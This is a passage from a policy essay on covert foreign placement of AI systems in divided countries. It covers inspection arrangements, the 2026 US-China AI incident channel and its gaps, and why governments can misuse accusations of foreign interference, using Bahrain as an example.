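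This would mainly improve the chance of a response. It would do little for detection, since a sponsor planning to help a faction would not declare. Inspections could check what states had declared, but they could miss what states hid. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the country ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments later gave inspectors wider rights to information and access, but servers are much easier to hide than most nuclear plants.

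An agreement inside the host country may be more practical. In the invented example of the divided government, the interior and defence ministries could each have listed their foreign AI systems and let a technician trusted by both make surprise visits. The defence ministry would then have had grounds to inspect the payroll servers before the coalition broke down. Both ministries would have to accept visits to sensitive offices, and a ministry already hiding something would have reason to refuse, though refusing would give the other ministry some reason for suspicion.

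### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China announced the closest thing to an international mechanism in September 2026. They had held their first dialogue on AI that month under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 25 September, the White House said the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two governments' statements side by side, and they are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese wrote "AI".

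Neither statement explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that there was no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify using the channel, and no description of the information each side would share. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the investor Stephen Wu, who was still asking how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end".

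In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, described some of the missing steps. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

The clearest development since then came on 20 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders, who had met again in Shenzhen, had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

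The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A limited search of news coverage up to early December found no report that it took place or that anyone had used the channel. The meeting may have happened without publicity, but the public evidence shows only an agreement to create the channel.

Even a working line would be of limited use against covert prepositioning. Most public discussion of the line concerns accidents, such as an AI agent that breaks into another country's computers by mistake. A state that deliberately hides something in another country has no reason to report it. The host country would often be a third state with no access to the line. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue as part of trade talks, an awkward setting for sharing intelligence about a secret operation.

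The two governments could still use the channel to give a private warning, or to ask a question before making a public accusation. If Washington found an unexplained Chinese system in a divided country's ministry, it could ask Beijing about the system first. Beijing might lie, but it might also identify an ordinary commercial contract that Washington could check.

### False accusations

Accusing the wrong state starts a quarrel with it, lets the real sponsor escape, and makes other governments more likely to doubt the next accusation. If a government accuses whenever it is 75% sure, and its estimates are sound, one accusation in four will be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable when a government is only questioning another state privately, but 75% confidence is a poor basis for retaliation.

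Members of the accused faction may suffer more than the supposed sponsor. A government can call an opposition party a tool of a foreign state, seize its computers and ban it, whether or not that state placed anything with it.

Bahrain shows that accusations of foreign interference can be politically convenient even when the threat is real. When mass protests broke out in 2011, officials blamed Iran. An independent commission appointed by the king reported that November that the government's evidence did not establish a discernible link between Iran and specific incidents during the protests. In later years, Bahraini forces recovered weapons that very probably came from Iran. In 2016 a court dissolved al-Wefaq, the country's largest legal opposition group, after the government accused it of encouraging violence and foreign interference. The weapons found with militants did not show that al-Wefaq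 had received any.

AI makes this kind of charge easier to invent. Opposition parties, newspapers and charities use foreign models because most countries have few of their own. Some of these groups also hide their internet connections for safety. A prosecutor could present a downloaded Chinese model, a VPN and an unexplained payment as signs of a foreign plot. But the earlier calculation for public models showed that finding such a model barely changes the probability of a placement.

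A government can protect itself and the public by requiring less evidence to disconnect equipment than to act against people. It can disconnect a suspicious system quickly, keep a sealed copy and restore the system if the suspicion proves wrong. Arresting politicians or banning a party should require evidence, tested in a court the government does not control, that the accused knew about the sponsor and agreed to help it. The ruling party's foreign AI systems should undergo the same inspection, because otherwise the rule against covert support would protect whichever faction already held power.
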